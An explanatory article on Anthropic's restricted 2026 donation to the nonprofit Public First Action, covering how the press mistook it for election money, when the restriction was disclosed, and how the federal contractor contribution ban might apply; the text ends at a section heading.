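# Anthropic's restricted donation to Public First Action and its conflict with the Trump administration

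## What did Anthropic give to Public First Action, and why did people think it was election money?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, an American nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation. In April, Anthropic disclosed that it had given the money on the condition that Public First Action not use it to influence federal elections. Transformer broke the news in *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. The condition contradicted two months of reporting, including Transformer's own, that had treated the gift as money for the November midterms.

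The disclosure came while Anthropic was in court against the Trump administration, which had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and labelled it a national security risk as a supplier. Some of the press, including the Brazilian magazine Exame, concluded that Anthropic had spoken up to limit the regulatory and political damage to itself. Judging whether they were right depends partly on knowing what Anthropic had told the public in February and why almost everyone who read it thought of campaign money.

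### How nonprofit money reaches elections

Public First Action is a tax-exempt "social welfare" organisation under section 501(c)(4) of the US tax code. The IRS, the federal tax agency, does not count campaigning for or against a candidate as social welfare, but it lets a 501(c)(4) do some campaigning as long as this is not the group's primary activity. Charities under section 501(c)(3) may not campaign at all, as the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025) explains.

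It is unclear how much campaigning counts as "primary". According to Transformer, the rule is usually interpreted to mean that political activity must stay below half of the organisation's spending, though the true limit may be much lower. Campaign Legal Center's *What Is Dark Money?* describes the limits as vague and says that federal regulators almost never enforce them. A 501(c)(4) also doesn't have to disclose its donors to the public, which is why critics call the money such groups spend on elections "dark money".

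A super PAC is a political committee that exists to influence elections. Super PACs emerged after the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision of January 2010 allowed companies and unions to spend without limit on elections. Under the rules described in the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*, a super PAC may raise and spend any amount to elect or defeat federal candidates, but it may not give money to those candidates or their parties. It must also report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees federal campaign finance. Most companies may give to a super PAC, but federal contractors may not, according to the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*, an exception that later mattered for Anthropic.

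A company can give to a 501(c)(4), which can then give to a super PAC that buys advertisements telling people how to vote. The super PAC names the nonprofit as its donor in its report to the FEC, and the company's name does not appear there.

By 2026 this was the usual practice. Massoglia (2025), in *Dark Money Hit a Record High of $1.9 Billion*, calculated that nonprofits and shell companies with undisclosed donors gave $1.3 billion to super PACs in the 2024 election cycle, more than in the previous two cycles combined. Such groups had once preferred to buy their own campaign advertisements, and reported about $309 million of direct spending to the FEC in 2012. In 2024 nonprofits with undisclosed donors reported only $43 million. One Nation, a nonprofit with ties to Senate Republicans, did both in 2024. It spent about $123 million, of which $59.3 million went to advertising and more than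 $63 million to an allied super PAC.

A nonprofit can also get involved in elections without paying a super PAC, by running "issue ads" that praise or criticise a politician's record but avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat". Massoglia notes that the FEC generally requires no report of such an ad unless it runs on television or radio within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. So a journalist who learned in February 2026 that a company had given $20 million to a politically active 501(c)(4) had at least three possible uses to consider: teaching the public about policy, which is the purpose of the tax status; issue ads about particular politicians; and transfers to super PACs, where a great deal of such money had recently gone.

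### Public First and Leading the Future

Former members of Congress Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, founded Public First Action in 2025. Slashdot's *Two Former US Congressmen Announce Fundraising for Candidates Supporting AI Regulation* quotes The Hill's report that they would set up separate Republican and Democratic super PACs and raise $50 million to elect candidates who favoured AI safeguards. They launched the nonprofit, which was to advocate for AI policy, as part of the same effort.

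The resulting network consists of Public First Action at the centre and three aligned super PACs. According to Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page in a database of political money, Carson leads Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; Stewart leads Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans; and the third super PAC, Public First, works with both parties. Reporters have often used "Public First" to mean the nonprofit, the super PAC or the whole network.

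Public First Action's website says its mission is to educate Americans about AI and advance a policy agenda of safeguards. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* quotes that mission and points out that the group also sends money to all three super PACs. One such transfer, of $50,000 to Defending Our Values on December 24, 2025, was already on record when Anthropic made its gift. That sum was trivial, but by the end of September 2026 Public First Action had supplied roughly $7.9 million of the $8.4 million that Defending Our Values had raised, according to FEC data in Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*.

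Public First Action wants AI companies to be more open about their models and supports export controls that keep advanced chips from America's adversaries. It also opposes federal pre-emption, meaning a national law that would override state AI laws. The public radio station WYSU (2026) quotes the group as saying that it "opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards". It would accept a national standard if it were strong enough.

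The group planned to press these aims in election campaigns. It intended to back 30 to 50 candidates from both parties in state and federal races, according to the news agency AFP's *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026). Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026), published the day after Anthropic's announcement, described a questionnaire the group had prepared for House, Senate, governor and attorney general candidates, covering transparency, child protection, the effect of AI on jobs, national security and whistleblowers.

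Later that February, Carson told the New York Times that his group had raised nearly $50 million, although Transformer could not establish whether he meant the nonprofit or the super PACs. If he meant the nonprofit, it could have spent almost $25 million on campaign work under the usual interpretation of the tax rule, more than Anthropic's entire gift. The rule applies to an organisation's budget as a whole rather than to each donation, so Public First Action's 501(c)(4) status did not by itself keep Anthropic's money out of elections. Only a separate condition on the gift could do that, and in February nobody outside the two organisations had reason to suspect there was one.

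Carson and Stewart built all this to counter Leading the Future, a super PAC network that favours lighter regulation of AI. It launched in August 2025 with a promised $100 million and the support of Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Fortune (2025) reported that it would back both Democrats and Republicans and side with David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Its model was Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which had spent heavily in 2024 against candidates sceptical of the industry. Josh Vlasto, a former adviser to Fairshake, co-leads Leading the Future.

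Accounts of how much money Leading the Future had in February 2026 vary because the network's own figures are much larger than those in its official filings. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which covers August 15 to December 31, 2025, lists receipts of $50.3 million and $39.3 million left in the bank. Nearly all of the receipts came from four people. Andreessen Horowitz's management company contributed $25 million, half of it attributed to each of the founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, while Brockman and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. The AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000.

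Bloomberg's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) calculated from the filings that Leading the Future and its affiliated groups had $49.6 million in cash at the start of the year. The network claimed to have raised $125 million and to hold $70 million. NOTUS, a Washington news site, reported that these larger totals came from the committee and included nonprofits that do not file such reports with the FEC. Pigman attributed the $125 million to "official filings", but the super PAC's own report does not support this.

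The $20 million gift looked substantial because it equaled about two fifths of the rival network's $49.6 million in documented cash. It also came from a single company that was growing quickly and could presumably give again.

### The announcement of February 12

Anthropic (2026) announced the gift in a post on its website on February 12. In most of the post, the company argued for regulation. It wrote that AI brings large benefits, but that people already use it to automate cyberattacks, and future systems might help make dangerous weapons or act outside their users' control. It cited a poll in which 69% of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and complained that no federal framework was in sight. Anthropic said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made policy.

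Anthropic then listed four priorities that it shared with Public First Action:

- transparency rules that let the public see how the developers of the most advanced models manage risk;
- a robust federal framework for AI, with no pre-emption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards;
- export controls on AI chips;
- targeted regulation of the nearest high risks, namely AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks.

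Anthropic called Public First Action a "bipartisan 501(c)(4)" and said the money was meant to support public education about AI, promote safeguards and keep America ahead in the technology. It also said the policies were not partisan and would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself. None of the stated aims is electoral, and the announcement does not use the words "candidate", "election" or "super PAC".

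A few sentences later, Anthropic uses the language of a political contest. It lamented that there were "few organized efforts to help mobilize people and politicians" who understood the stakes, while "vast resources" had gone to "political organizations that oppose these efforts". Public First Action, it wrote, was "working to fill that gap". Anthropic named no opponent, but anybody who followed AI policy would have thought of Leading the Future, which was putting its resources into elections. If the gap was in campaign spending, filling it meant spending on campaigns. But the passage could also be about advocacy in general, and mobilizing politicians might only mean lobbying them.

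Anthropic's February post did not say what Public First Action could do with the money. One sentence could have settled whether the gift could pay for campaigning, which the post neither suggested nor ruled out. When Anthropic (2026) announced a second gift of $20 million in July, it stated that neither donation could be used to influence the election of any candidate. By then it had already had to explain itself to Transformer. It is hard to tell from the text whether the February post was deliberately vague. A company that regarded the gift as policy education might not have thought to deny an electoral purpose, but Anthropic's staff can hardly have missed that the recipient had super PACs attached.

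### How the press described the gift

Public First Action began advertising on the same Thursday. In Tennessee, the nonprofit itself launched an ad supporting the Kids Online Safety Act and a bill for a national AI framework, both by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who was also running for governor. In Nebraska, the super PAC Defending Our Values advertised for Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican seeking re-election who supports restricting sales of AI chips to foreign adversaries.

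The law treats the two very differently, since a nonprofit that praises a senator's bills may be running an issue ad, whereas a super PAC exists to win elections. But one network launched both campaigns together, within hours of Anthropic's post. Public First Action did not reveal what the campaigns cost, and it had disclosed no funds beyond Anthropic's $20 million, so Anthropic was the only disclosed donor people could connect to the ads.

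Emily Birnbaum of Bloomberg covered the gift and the advertisements in one story, *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*. In the text, she wrote more precisely that the money was going to "a political advocacy group" and that the group was backing congressional candidates. Even a super PAC may not give money to a federal candidate, so the headline can only have meant spending on the candidates' behalf. It left out that Public First Action decides what to spend a particular donor's money on, and the restriction governed that decision.

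Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (Rozen, 2026) opened by saying that Anthropic "will spend $20 million to back U.S. political candidates", citing a company statement. Anthropic's post contains no such commitment. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* stayed closer to the post and called the recipient an advocacy group, but said the gift mattered because super PACs were raising millions to sway voters.

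Other outlets got the recipient wrong. The headline of Semafor's *Anthropic donates to super PAC focused on AI safety* (2026) called the nonprofit a super PAC, as did Pigman's report for AFP the next day. The New York Times, quoted at length in Political Wire's *Anthropic and OpenAI Have Dueling Super PACs* (2026), wrote that Anthropic "said that it was putting $20 million into a new super PAC operation". Like Reuters and Semafor, the Times attributed the claim to the company. Spokespeople may have told reporters more than Anthropic published. If they did not, three newsrooms independently mistook their own inference for a statement by Anthropic.

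Still, it was reasonable to infer that the money was meant for the midterms. Carson and Stewart had promised to elect candidates, their nonprofit had already paid one of their super PACs, and over a billion dollars had moved the same way in the previous election cycle. The only evidence against this was the phrase "public education", which political nonprofits of every kind use to describe their work. Calling Public First Action a super PAC was a mistake that reading Anthropic's post would have prevented, but no published document would have corrected the belief about the midterms.

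Within a week, the belief appeared in press descriptions of the Public First network. On February 19, Bloomberg's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that a political action committee "backed by Anthropic PBC" was spending $450,000 to support Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written one of the first state AI safety laws and was running for Congress. Leading the Future's side had already spent $1.1 million against him. The committee was the network's Democratic super PAC, and its spending was election spending. Even after the correction, Citation Needed's database, which includes donations from as late as June 2026, still describes the super PAC Public First as "funded chiefly by the AI company Anthropic".

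## What exactly did Anthropic disclose in April 2026, and what prompted it?

For two months Anthropic let the press believe it was paying for midterm campaigns. Then Transformer asked the company whether its gift complied with the law barring government contractors from making political contributions. A spokesperson answered that "Anthropic restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections" and that it had given the money "exclusively in support of" the nonprofit's work to teach the public about AI policy and promote safe AI.

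The second statement mostly repeats the February announcement, in which Anthropic had already written about public education and safeguards, but it adds the word "exclusively". In February Anthropic listed purposes without ruling any out, so a reader could take public education to be one of several uses of the money.

Transformer published its report between Monday, April 13, and Wednesday, April 15, 2026. It said the super PACs' quarterly filings were expected "this week", and Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reported that Leading the Future's filing for that quarter came out on the Wednesday. Public First Action had sent Transformer a statement the week before, so the reporting took at least several days, and Anthropic may have had time to choose its words.

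Anthropic made the disclosure in response to an inquiry, though it had ignored a similar one before. On November 25, 2025, the New York Times reported that senior Anthropic employees were discussing how the company could spend money to influence politics. The Washington Examiner then pointed out in *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* that Anthropic was a federal contractor, with a Defense Department contract from that July worth up to $200 million. The Examiner asked Anthropic whether it would donate to Public First and got no response. Neither Carson nor a spokesperson for the group would commit to refusing Anthropic's money.

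So the legal question was public before Anthropic donated anything. Someone at the company had probably considered it by February, and a lawyer would want to be able to point to a restriction like this one if the question came up.

Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had mentioned the restriction before April, even though, as Transformer noted, prominent stories in Bloomberg, the Washington Post and Transformer itself had assumed that Anthropic's money would reach the super PACs. Transformer argued that the ambiguity had probably helped Public First Action. With Anthropic apparently behind it, the group looked like a credible counterweight to Leading the Future, and people could expect many millions more to follow. That might attract other donors and reassure politicians that they could support regulation without losing an election. Transformer suggested that the group could turn out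 to be a "paper tiger" without Anthropic's money for campaigns.

Later fundraising makes that look too harsh. On June 30, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing more since February. If both claims are right, other donors had supplied at least $60 million, though some of them may have given because they thought Anthropic was paying for campaigns too.

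### What stayed undisclosed

Neither organisation has published the grant agreement. Outsiders know of the restriction only from a few sentences by spokespeople and, since July, one on Anthropic's website. Those sentences leave out how the agreement defines "influence", which matters for a group that advertises about politicians. They also leave out when the parties agreed on the condition and what happens if Public First Action breaks it. A donor can require a separate bank account, regular spending reports or the return of misused money, but Anthropic has not said whether it asked for any of these.

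Public First Action was no more forthcoming. Its spokesperson, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, gave Transformer a statement but did not answer these questions:

- whether the nearly $50 million that Carson had told the New York Times about belonged to the nonprofit or to the super PACs;
- how much any of the groups had raised to date;
- what portion of the nonprofit's contributions could pay for election work.

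In Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (April 16, 2026), Carson put the nonprofit's cash on hand at more than $50 million. Anthropic had given $20 million, so at least $30 million came from other donors. Carson's figure doesn't show how much of the cash could go into campaigns, since those donors may have attached their own conditions.

It was also unclear who had paid for the super PACs' advertisements if Anthropic's money could not be used for them. When Transformer published its report, the three committees had disclosed $3.48 million of election spending, but the only recorded contribution from Public First Action was $50,000 to Defending Our Values in December.

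The quarterly filings showed that Public First Action was the main source of the super PACs' money, but they didn't identify the nonprofit's own donors. In a follow-up the next week, Transformer reported that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to the super PACs. Six individuals had also given to them directly, including Jan Leike and Peter Lofgren, who both work at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who gave $500,000. Transformer concluded that the $5.5 million must have come from donors other than Anthropic who had chosen to stay anonymous. Public First Action declined to comment on its donors, as is its general policy.

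### From "federal elections" to all elections

Anthropic described the restriction more broadly in July than in April. In April, it said the restriction covered "federal elections". On July 21, when it announced its second $20 million donation, Anthropic wrote that the restriction applied to both donations and covered candidates "for federal, state, or local office".

By then, a Public First spokesman had confirmed in CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), published on July 9, that the money was for educating the public on AI policy and not for political purposes. Taken literally, that would exclude even more than Anthropic's July wording, because lobbying for a bill is also political. But CNBC was paraphrasing, and the spokesman may have said something narrower.

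Public First Action's first advertising campaign shows why the difference between federal and state elections matters. The nonprofit's Tennessee ad supported two bills by Senator Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor, a state office. Anthropic's money could have paid for that ad under the April wording even if the ad's only purpose had been to elect her governor, but under the July wording only if the ad counted as education about the bills.

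Federal records would not reveal much about spending of this kind. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*, notes that the FEC does not list donations to candidates for governor, so he had to search state databases to find a gift to Blackburn's campaign. The difference between the two wordings also affected more than one race, since Public First Action planned to back other candidates for state office.

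The change has two plausible explanations. The agreement may have covered every election from the start, and the spokesperson mentioned only federal ones in April because Transformer had asked about a federal law. Or the parties may have widened an agreement that originally covered only federal elections, perhaps while negotiating the second gift.

The July post fits the first explanation slightly better, since Anthropic wrote there that it had made both donations "exclusively" for education and policy work. But the sentence about elections is in the present tense, so it covers only what Public First Action may not do with the money now. The group may have been allowed to spend some of it on state races between February and July. Neither version covers state ballot measures, in which people vote on a policy rather than a candidate.

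### How the press updated its account

Apart from Transformer, none of the outlets that described the gift as campaign money appears to have published a formal correction. Birnbaum's February story on Bloomberg Government's site still has its headline about $20 million for candidates.

One reason may be that few people saw the news. Transformer (2026) said in an April 9 job advertisement that it had just over 11,000 subscribers and a newsroom of four. Bloomberg and Reuters had reported the opposite to a far larger readership. Outlets also had little incentive to revisit a two-month-old story over something a company had told a competitor.

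New stories about the network were slow to mention the restriction. Axios, in its April 16 story on the filings, called Anthropic the group's sole disclosed donor but did not mention any limit on the money. It left the limit out again on June 30, when it reported the $80 million total. CNBC reported the limit on July 9. A week later, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) explained that the super PAC could spend Dario Amodei's personal donation on campaigns, then mentioned the company's $20 million without explaining that different terms applied to it.

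Coverage improved after Anthropic put the restriction on its website. Axios (2026) reported it on July 22. The same day, Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) called the recipient "a lobbying organization that supports AI regulation". In February, Reuters had written that Anthropic would spend the first $20 million backing candidates.

Some of the confusion has persisted anyway. The introduction to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), published on September 29, lists Anthropic among companies and individuals that together gave over $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups "in an open effort to elect candidates" who would advance their preferred policies. That contradicts Anthropic's account of its gifts. Campaign Legal Center may think the restriction makes no real difference, which is defensible, but it does not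 argue that in the introduction.

Even the *Anthropic* page in Transformer's database of political money lists the company's $40 million as donations to "AI-related political spending organizations". That phrase accurately describes the recipient, but a reader could easily think it describes how the money is used.

### When Anthropic set the restriction

Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action has publicly said when the restriction was put in place. The date matters because President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products on February 27, after the company announced the gift on February 12 but before it disclosed the restriction in mid-April. At the time of the disclosure, Anthropic was fighting the government in court.

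If Anthropic set the condition by February 12, it cannot have been reacting to the presidential directive, which came at least fifteen days later. But the directive and the lawsuits could still have influenced its decision to tell Transformer about the condition. Anyone who argues that Anthropic was trying to limit the damage to itself therefore needs to specify whether they mean the restriction or the disclosure, because the timing evidence differs.

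An early date seems more likely. Anthropic used the past tense in both of its accounts, saying that it "restricted" the donation and that both donations "were made" exclusively for certain purposes. Donors normally set conditions before they hand over the money, since they have little leverage afterwards. Anthropic also had reason to be careful from the beginning, because it had held its Defense Department contract since July 2025 and a newspaper had already asked it about donating to this group.

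The evidence is still weak, because all of it comes from Anthropic or from guesses about how a sensible donor would behave. By April the company had something to gain from having imposed such a condition. The February announcement adds little, because it says only that Anthropic "is contributing" the money. Anthropic may not yet have paid or even signed an agreement, and the parties could have settled the terms days or weeks later.

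According to Citation Needed, Public First Action made a series of transfers to its super PACs between February 17 and February 24. Together with the $50,000 from December, they total $5.55 million, the same sum that Transformer attributed to donors other than Anthropic. That attribution holds only if the restriction was already in force by February 17, five days after the announcement. If Anthropic added the restriction in March, some of its money could already have gone to the super PACs, and its unqualified statement in April would have been misleading. Nothing on record suggests that this happened, and a dated copy of the agreement would rule it out.

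Even if the condition dates from February 12, it may not predate the quarrel with the administration. The law firm BCLP, which drafted a brief supporting Anthropic, writes that the government acted against the company after the two sides failed to agree on limits to the military use of its AI. Anthropic may therefore have known about the disagreement when it set the terms of the donation.

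## Was Anthropic barred from funding election campaigns as a federal contractor?

Anthropic was very probably a federal contractor when it announced its gift on February 12, 2026, and federal contractors may not put money into federal elections. Giving the $20 million to a federal super PAC would have broken the law as the FEC reads it, but Anthropic gave it to a nonprofit. Lawyers are much less sure how the ban applies to such gifts, and the restriction on the donation meant Anthropic did not have to resolve that question.

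### What the ban covers

Congress first banned political contributions by federal contractors in 1940. The current ban, *Contributions by Government contractors* in the U.S. Code, applies to anyone who contracts with a federal agency to provide personal services, supply goods or equipment, or sell land or buildings, if at least part of the payment comes from money appropriated by Congress. A contractor may not "directly or indirectly" contribute to a party, a political committee or a candidate, or "to any person for any political purpose or use". It also may not promise a contribution, even implicitly, and nobody may knowingly ask it for one.

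The Federal Election Campaign Act, which contains the ban, defines a contribution as something of value that a person gives to influence a federal election. A contractor may therefore hire lobbyists, fund research or support a group that teaches the public about policy. Anthropic echoed the Act's definition by using the word "influence" in its April statement to Transformer, in effect denying that it had made a contribution in the legal sense.

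Under the FEC's regulations, which appear in the eCFR's *Federal Contractors*, the ban starts when negotiations begin or when the agency sends out its request for proposals, whichever comes first. It ends when the contractor finishes the work or the negotiations stop, whichever comes later. So it covers even a company that bids and loses, until its negotiations end. The contract must be directly with the federal government, so selling to a state doesn't trigger the ban, even if the state pays with federal money.

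Federal law already forbids corporations from giving to federal candidates and parties, even if they have no government contracts. For a corporation, the contractor ban therefore matters mainly because it prohibits the kinds of spending that *Citizens United* opened to corporations. According to the FEC's *Federal government contractors (2024)*, a contractor may not give to a super PAC or buy its own advertisements that expressly call for a candidate's election or defeat.

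A contractor's employees, officers and shareholders may contribute their own money, so the two Anthropic employees who gave to the Public First network's super PACs did not violate this law by doing so. The company may also pay the running costs of a political action committee that collects voluntary donations from its staff. Anthropic registered one, AnthroPAC, on April 3, 2026, according to *Anthropic Launches “AnthroPAC,” Escalating Its Role in US AI Politics* (Oramas, 2026).

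State and local elections are exempt too, which helps explain the two versions of Anthropic's restriction. The April version matches the contractor ban exactly, while the July version goes further than the ban requires. There may have been a legal reason for the broader wording. Covington lawyers Garrahan and Railey (2026) point out in *The Six Top Compliance Mistakes by Corporations in an Election Year* that about half of the states prohibit corporate contributions in their own elections, and that many also have contractor rules. A national group would have had to check the law in each state before spending one company's money on governors' races.

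### Why the courts upheld the ban

Three people working under individual federal contracts sued the FEC in 2011, arguing that the ban violated the First Amendment and treated them worse than others in a similar position. In *Wagner v. FEC* (2015), the full U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit unanimously ruled against them.

The plaintiffs wanted the court to judge the ban under strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American constitutional law. According to the FEC's summary, the judges instead used the "closely drawn" test, which the Supreme Court applies to limits on contributions. Under that test, the government must show a sufficiently important interest and avoid restricting political association more than necessary.

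The court found that the ban served two such interests. It prevents people from trading contributions for contracts, or appearing to, and it protects merit-based administration, in which officials choose contractors for the quality of their work rather than their donations. The judges reviewed a long history of corruption and of laws against it, and concluded that more money would be exchanged for contracts without the ban. They also thought the ban was narrow enough, since contractors keep other ways to take part in politics and may contribute again once their contracts end. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in January 2016.

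*Wagner* was a narrow decision and did not settle whether Congress may stop a company from giving to a super PAC. Two of the plaintiffs had finished their contracts by the time of the decision, so the court considered only the claim of the third, Jan Miller. The D.C. Circuit (2015) held that Miller could challenge the ban only as it applied to gifts to candidates and parties. The plaintiffs had also deliberately left corporations and independent spending out of their challenge, according to the text of the opinion on FindLaw.

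### How the FEC has treated gifts to super PACs

The FEC has acted as though Congress may bar federal contractors from giving to super PACs. Suffolk Construction, a Massachusetts builder, gave $200,000 in 2015 to Priorities USA Action, a super PAC that supported Hillary Clinton. Campaign Legal Center and another watchdog complained, the super PAC returned the money, and Suffolk paid a $34,000 penalty. Campaign Legal Center's *FEC Fines Government Contractor that Gave Hillary Clinton Super PAC $200,000* describes the fine as apparently the first of its kind.

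A later case, against Marathon Petroleum, is a closer match for a large company with little government business. Marathon gave $1.5 million to two super PACs in 2019 and 2020, while its Detroit office was bidding for and then carrying out a $1 million contract to supply jet fuel to a Pentagon agency. The lawyers who approved the contributions did not know about the bid, and Marathon got its money back once it learned of the problem. The commissioners still voted 6–0 to pursue the case, and Marathon paid $85,000, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *FEC Punishes Major Oil Company For Super PAC Contributions* (2022).

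Marathon also argued that the ban was unconstitutional when applied to super PACs. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court reasoned that spending a candidate does not control cannot corrupt the candidate the way a direct gift can. If so, the fear of corruption cannot justify stopping a contractor from paying for such spending. The argument is serious, but it addresses only the corruption half of *Wagner*. An official may still damage merit-based administration by favouring a company that paid for helpful advertisements, even if nobody agreed on anything beforehand.

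Lawyers differ on how settled it is that the contractor ban covers super PACs. Akin Gump's *Before Contributing to a Super PAC* (2022) reports that the FEC rejected Marathon's argument. Wiley's lawyers think the commission probably could not have accepted it without a court ruling or a new law, and regard the issue as open. Llewelyn Engel, a lawyer who advises contractors, treats the ban as firm in Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractors Must Consider What Crosses Pay-to-Play Line* (2026) and warns clients against using super PACs as a workaround. Garrahan and Railey more cautiously call the inclusion of super PACs the FEC's "current position". To test that position in court, a company would have to be willing to be the defendant.

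The penalties have been modest. Political Law Briefing describes a settlement with a Florida disaster-response firm as the largest the FEC had obtained under the ban, and the Washington Examiner mentions another with the Hamilton Company.

| Contractor | Gave to super PACs | Penalty | Penalty as a share of the gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffolk Construction | $200,000 | $34,000 | 17% |
| Hamilton Company | $300,000 | $56,000 | 19% |
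| Marathon Petroleum | $1.5 million | $85,000 | 6% |
| Florida disaster-response firm | $525,000 | $125,000 | 24% |

At the same rates, a $20 million violation would bring a fine of about $1.1 million to $4.8 million. This is a rough guide, because none of these gifts came near that size. Anthropic could easily have paid such a fine, since it said on the day of the gift that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year. An official finding that it had broken a law against buying influence with the government would have been much more awkward, particularly because its case for regulation depends on people trusting its motives.

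Some companies have avoided the ban through their corporate structure. Chevron Corporation gave $2.5 million to a Republican super PAC in 2012. Public Citizen, a consumer watchdog, and several environmental groups complained that Chevron had numerous federal contracts. The FEC dismissed the complaint 5–1 after finding that the parent company, which had made the gift, was not itself a contractor, according to Inside Political Law's *In Chevron Case FEC Brings Clarity to the Federal Contractor Ban* (2014). Robert Weissman, the co-president of Public Citizen, argues in the Washington Examiner's *Millions in possibly illegal contributions have flooded politics this year* (2025) that this "essentially guts the law", because any business can put its contracts in one company and its donations in another.

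Anthropic probably could not have used the same defence. Birnbaum named the donor as Anthropic PBC, the company itself, and Anthropic's announcement of the Pentagon agreement does not mention a subsidiary.

### Was Anthropic a contractor?

The most obvious reason to think Anthropic was barred is its July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon, which Anthropic described as a "two-year prototype other transaction agreement". It is debatable whether such an agreement is a "contract" under the ban.

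Congress allows some agencies to pay for research and prototypes through other transaction agreements, which are exempt from some ordinary procurement rules. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* (2025) notes in its report on Anthropic's agreement that these agreements are legally binding. But the reference site PolicyRisk states that they "are not contracts, grants, or cooperative agreements". If the FEC took the same view, the Pentagon agreement would not have made Anthropic a contractor.

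The wording of the ban gives this argument some support. Congress listed personal services, goods, equipment and property, and a project to develop AI prototypes does not clearly fit any of these categories. Courts also have not settled how far such agreements count as procurement in other areas of law. *Seeking Connection to a Procurement or Proposed Procurement* (McCarty, 2026) describes a "legal gray zone" over where a company can challenge an award it considers unfair.

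I would expect the argument to fail all the same.

Calling something an "other transaction" exempts it from procurement regulations, but Congress had a different aim when it used the words "any contract" in its ban on contributions. In a case about Service Tire Truck Centers, a chain of repair shops that gave $50,000 to a super PAC, the FEC's lawyers argued that "contract" covers more than procurement contracts, according to Wiley's lawyers in *Corporations Beware! FEC Leaves Small Business in Crosshairs*. The Pentagon office that made the deal with Anthropic also announced it as one of several "contract awards" (CDAO, 2025).

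The purpose of the ban supports the same conclusion. PolicyRisk notes that the Pentagon may follow a prototype agreement with a production contract without holding a new competition. A company in Anthropic's position therefore has a lot to gain from officials' goodwill, and the D.C. Circuit thought contributions were dangerous in that situation. Still, the FEC does not appear to have decided a case about an other transaction agreement, so a careful lawyer could not have been certain.

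The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, had also listed Anthropic on USAi.gov and on GSA's multiple award schedule. USAi.gov gives agencies access to AI models, and the schedule is a set of long-term contracts under which agencies across the government can buy from commercial firms. A place on the schedule looks much more like an ordinary contract than the Pentagon agreement does. It would make Anthropic a contractor if the company held the schedule contract itself, but not if a reseller held it and sold Claude to agencies.

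Who signed the contract also matters for Anthropic's work through other companies. Palantir, a defence software company, has built Claude into systems on classified networks. If the government pays Palantir and Palantir pays Anthropic, Anthropic has no direct contract with the government for that work, so the work does not make Anthropic subject to the ban.

The Congressional Research Service found just one government contract with Anthropic on USAspending.gov, the official spending database. It was an $18,960 award from the State Department in 2026. Even a contract that small could trigger the ban, because the FEC affirmed in the Marathon case, as Akin Gump notes, that there is no exception for minor contracts. The commissioners dismissed the repair shop case, in which the government had spent about $10,000, because of its unusual circumstances, and they left the legal question open. They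 would probably have been less forgiving about a $20 million gift. The State Department award matters for the February gift only if the department had made it or begun negotiating it by then, but the Congressional Research Service gives only the year.

On February 12, the Pentagon agreement had about 17 months left to run. Anthropic was also negotiating with the Pentagon over the use of its models, and negotiating a contract is enough to trigger the ban. To show that it was free to contribute, Anthropic would have to explain why none of the agreement, the negotiations and the GSA schedule triggered the ban, and it has not publicly tried to do so. When Transformer asked about the contractor ban, the company's published answer addressed the restriction on its donation and did not dispute that Anthropic was a contractor.

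Anthropic's status became less certain over the following weeks. On February 27, President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for some of them, and GSA removed the company from both of its listings. A cancelled contract does not obviously fit the FEC's rule, which refers to the completion of work and the end of negotiations. A company that has stopped both work and negotiations can reasonably argue that the ban no longer covers it. But that argument would not apply to the February gift, because an illegal contribution does not become legal when the company later loses its contract.

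After a judge blocked the presidential directive on March 26, GSA restored Anthropic to USAi.gov and to the schedule. Anthropic was therefore probably a contractor again when Transformer questioned it in April and when it made its second $20 million gift in July. In September, an appeals court allowed the Pentagon to keep Anthropic's products off Pentagon systems. That ruling may have ended the company's status as a Pentagon contractor, but it would not have affected contracts with civilian agencies.

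### Giving through a nonprofit

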